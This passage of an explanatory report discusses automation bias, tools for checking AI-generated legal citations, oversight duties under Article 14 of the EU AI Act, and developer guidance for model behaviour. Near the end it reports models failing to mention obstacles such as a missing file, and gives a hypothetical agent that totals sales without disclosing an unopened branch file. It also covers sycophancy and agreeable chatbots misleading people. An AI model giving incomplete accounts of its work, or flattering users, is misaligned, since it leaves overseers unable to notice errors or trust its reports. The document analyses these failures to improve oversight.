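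Software can do part of the checking by looking up each citation in a legal database, which takes seconds. Some programs can also search the cited decision for a quotation. The table shows what each kind of check can find.

| Check | Case does not exist | Quotation is false | Case does not support the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look up the citation | Yes | No | No |
| Search the decision for the quotation | Yes | Yes | No |
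| Read the relevant part of the decision | Yes | Yes | Usually |

A search for quotations would have caught the errors in the original *Leiske* brief but missed those in the corrected version, because they were no longer in quotation marks. A language model could compare a claim with the decision, but the result would be another AI answer that could be wrong.

Programs that check references also raise false alarms. People who checked the references flagged by Xu and colleagues' program confirmed only about three in ten as invalid. An author who finds that the first few flagged references are real may stop checking before reaching an invented one.

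Lawyers might read fewer decisions if a program reports that all 20 of their citations exist, just as the medical students in Lyell's experiment checked less when the software gave no alert. They would file fewer invented cases but perhaps more real cases that don't support their claims. To prevent this, the program could open each decision at the cited page instead of marking the citation with a green tick. Irons and colleagues' results with retrieved paragraphs suggest that this would save time without making people accept more errors, though a paragraph may leave out context that changes its meaning.

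### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers human oversight of high-risk AI systems, such as those employers use to choose among job applicants. Developers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, interpret their output correctly, and disregard or override it. Those people must also be able to stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on the output, which the article calls automation bias.

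These duties don't apply yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that an amendment postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for systems used in sensitive areas such as employment and education, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

A general warning alone is a weak safeguard. Vicente and Matute's repeated experiment gave participants almost exactly this kind of warning, and they still followed nearly as many wrong labels as people who weren't warned. Vicente and Matute also point out that current legislation doesn't define what adequate human supervision involves. A developer could try to comply by adding a notice about automation bias or by using a tested design that helps people find errors, but only the tested design has much chance of changing what people accept.

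Article 14 is more specific about AI systems that identify people from biometric data such as faces. In most cases, nobody may act on an identification unless at least two people have separately verified it. Separate checks matter because Skitka's student pairs, who worked side by side, missed about as many of the aid's errors as students working alone. Even separate reviewers can make the same mistake if both see the AI's answer before they compare the faces.

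The article covers few of the everyday uses that cause trouble. A tool that helps a judge research the law can count as high-risk, but a chatbot that helps a lawyer write a brief or answers a tenant's question about her deposit generally does not.

### What developers ask of their models

In addition to the remedies above, which change how people receive an answer, developers can change the answer itself. Anthropic and OpenAI have both published guidance on how their models should behave.

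In its main document, Claude's constitution, Anthropic asks Claude to be open about how confident it is, avoid flattery, and disagree with experts when it has good reason to. Anthropic accepts that people will rely on Claude for some tasks but asks Claude not to encourage reliance they wouldn't endorse on reflection. In published instructions for the Claude app, Anthropic has also asked for the minimum formatting that makes an answer clear.

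OpenAI's equivalent, the Model Spec, instructs models not to be sycophantic and to keep the facts in their answers the same however a user phrases a question. Models should also express uncertainty in a way people can understand and should not encourage emotional reliance on themselves.

Models don't always meet these aims, as the sycophancy tests by Bhattacharjee and colleagues showed. In *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), OpenAI reports that in two tests its new models failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file, more often than GPT-6 Astra did. Additional instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, substantially reduced these omissions.

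Suppose a manager asks an AI agent to total the sales from 12 branches, and the agent can't open one branch's file. If it reports a total without mentioning this, the manager has no sign that anything is wrong and may never compare the number of files with the number of branches. Failing to notice the missing file would be an omission error, and neither a polite tone nor a general warning would make the gap easier to catch.

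Passing such tests may not change what people accept, because the tests measure only the model's output. Some research has directly tested how people respond when a model states its uncertainty. Irons and colleagues cite research in which first-person hedges, such as "I'm not sure, but", lowered trust in an AI system and made people's own answers more accurate. Steyvers and colleagues found that explanations matched to the model's own confidence brought readers' confidence closer to the model's accuracy. Both methods depend on the model being less confident when it is more likely to be wrong. Hedges on every answer would be no more useful than a general warning.

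The evidence on disagreement is mixed. Agreeable chatbots misled people in Batista and Griffiths' number puzzle but did no clear harm in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment. Plainer formatting has the least support because its effect on what people accept is untested.
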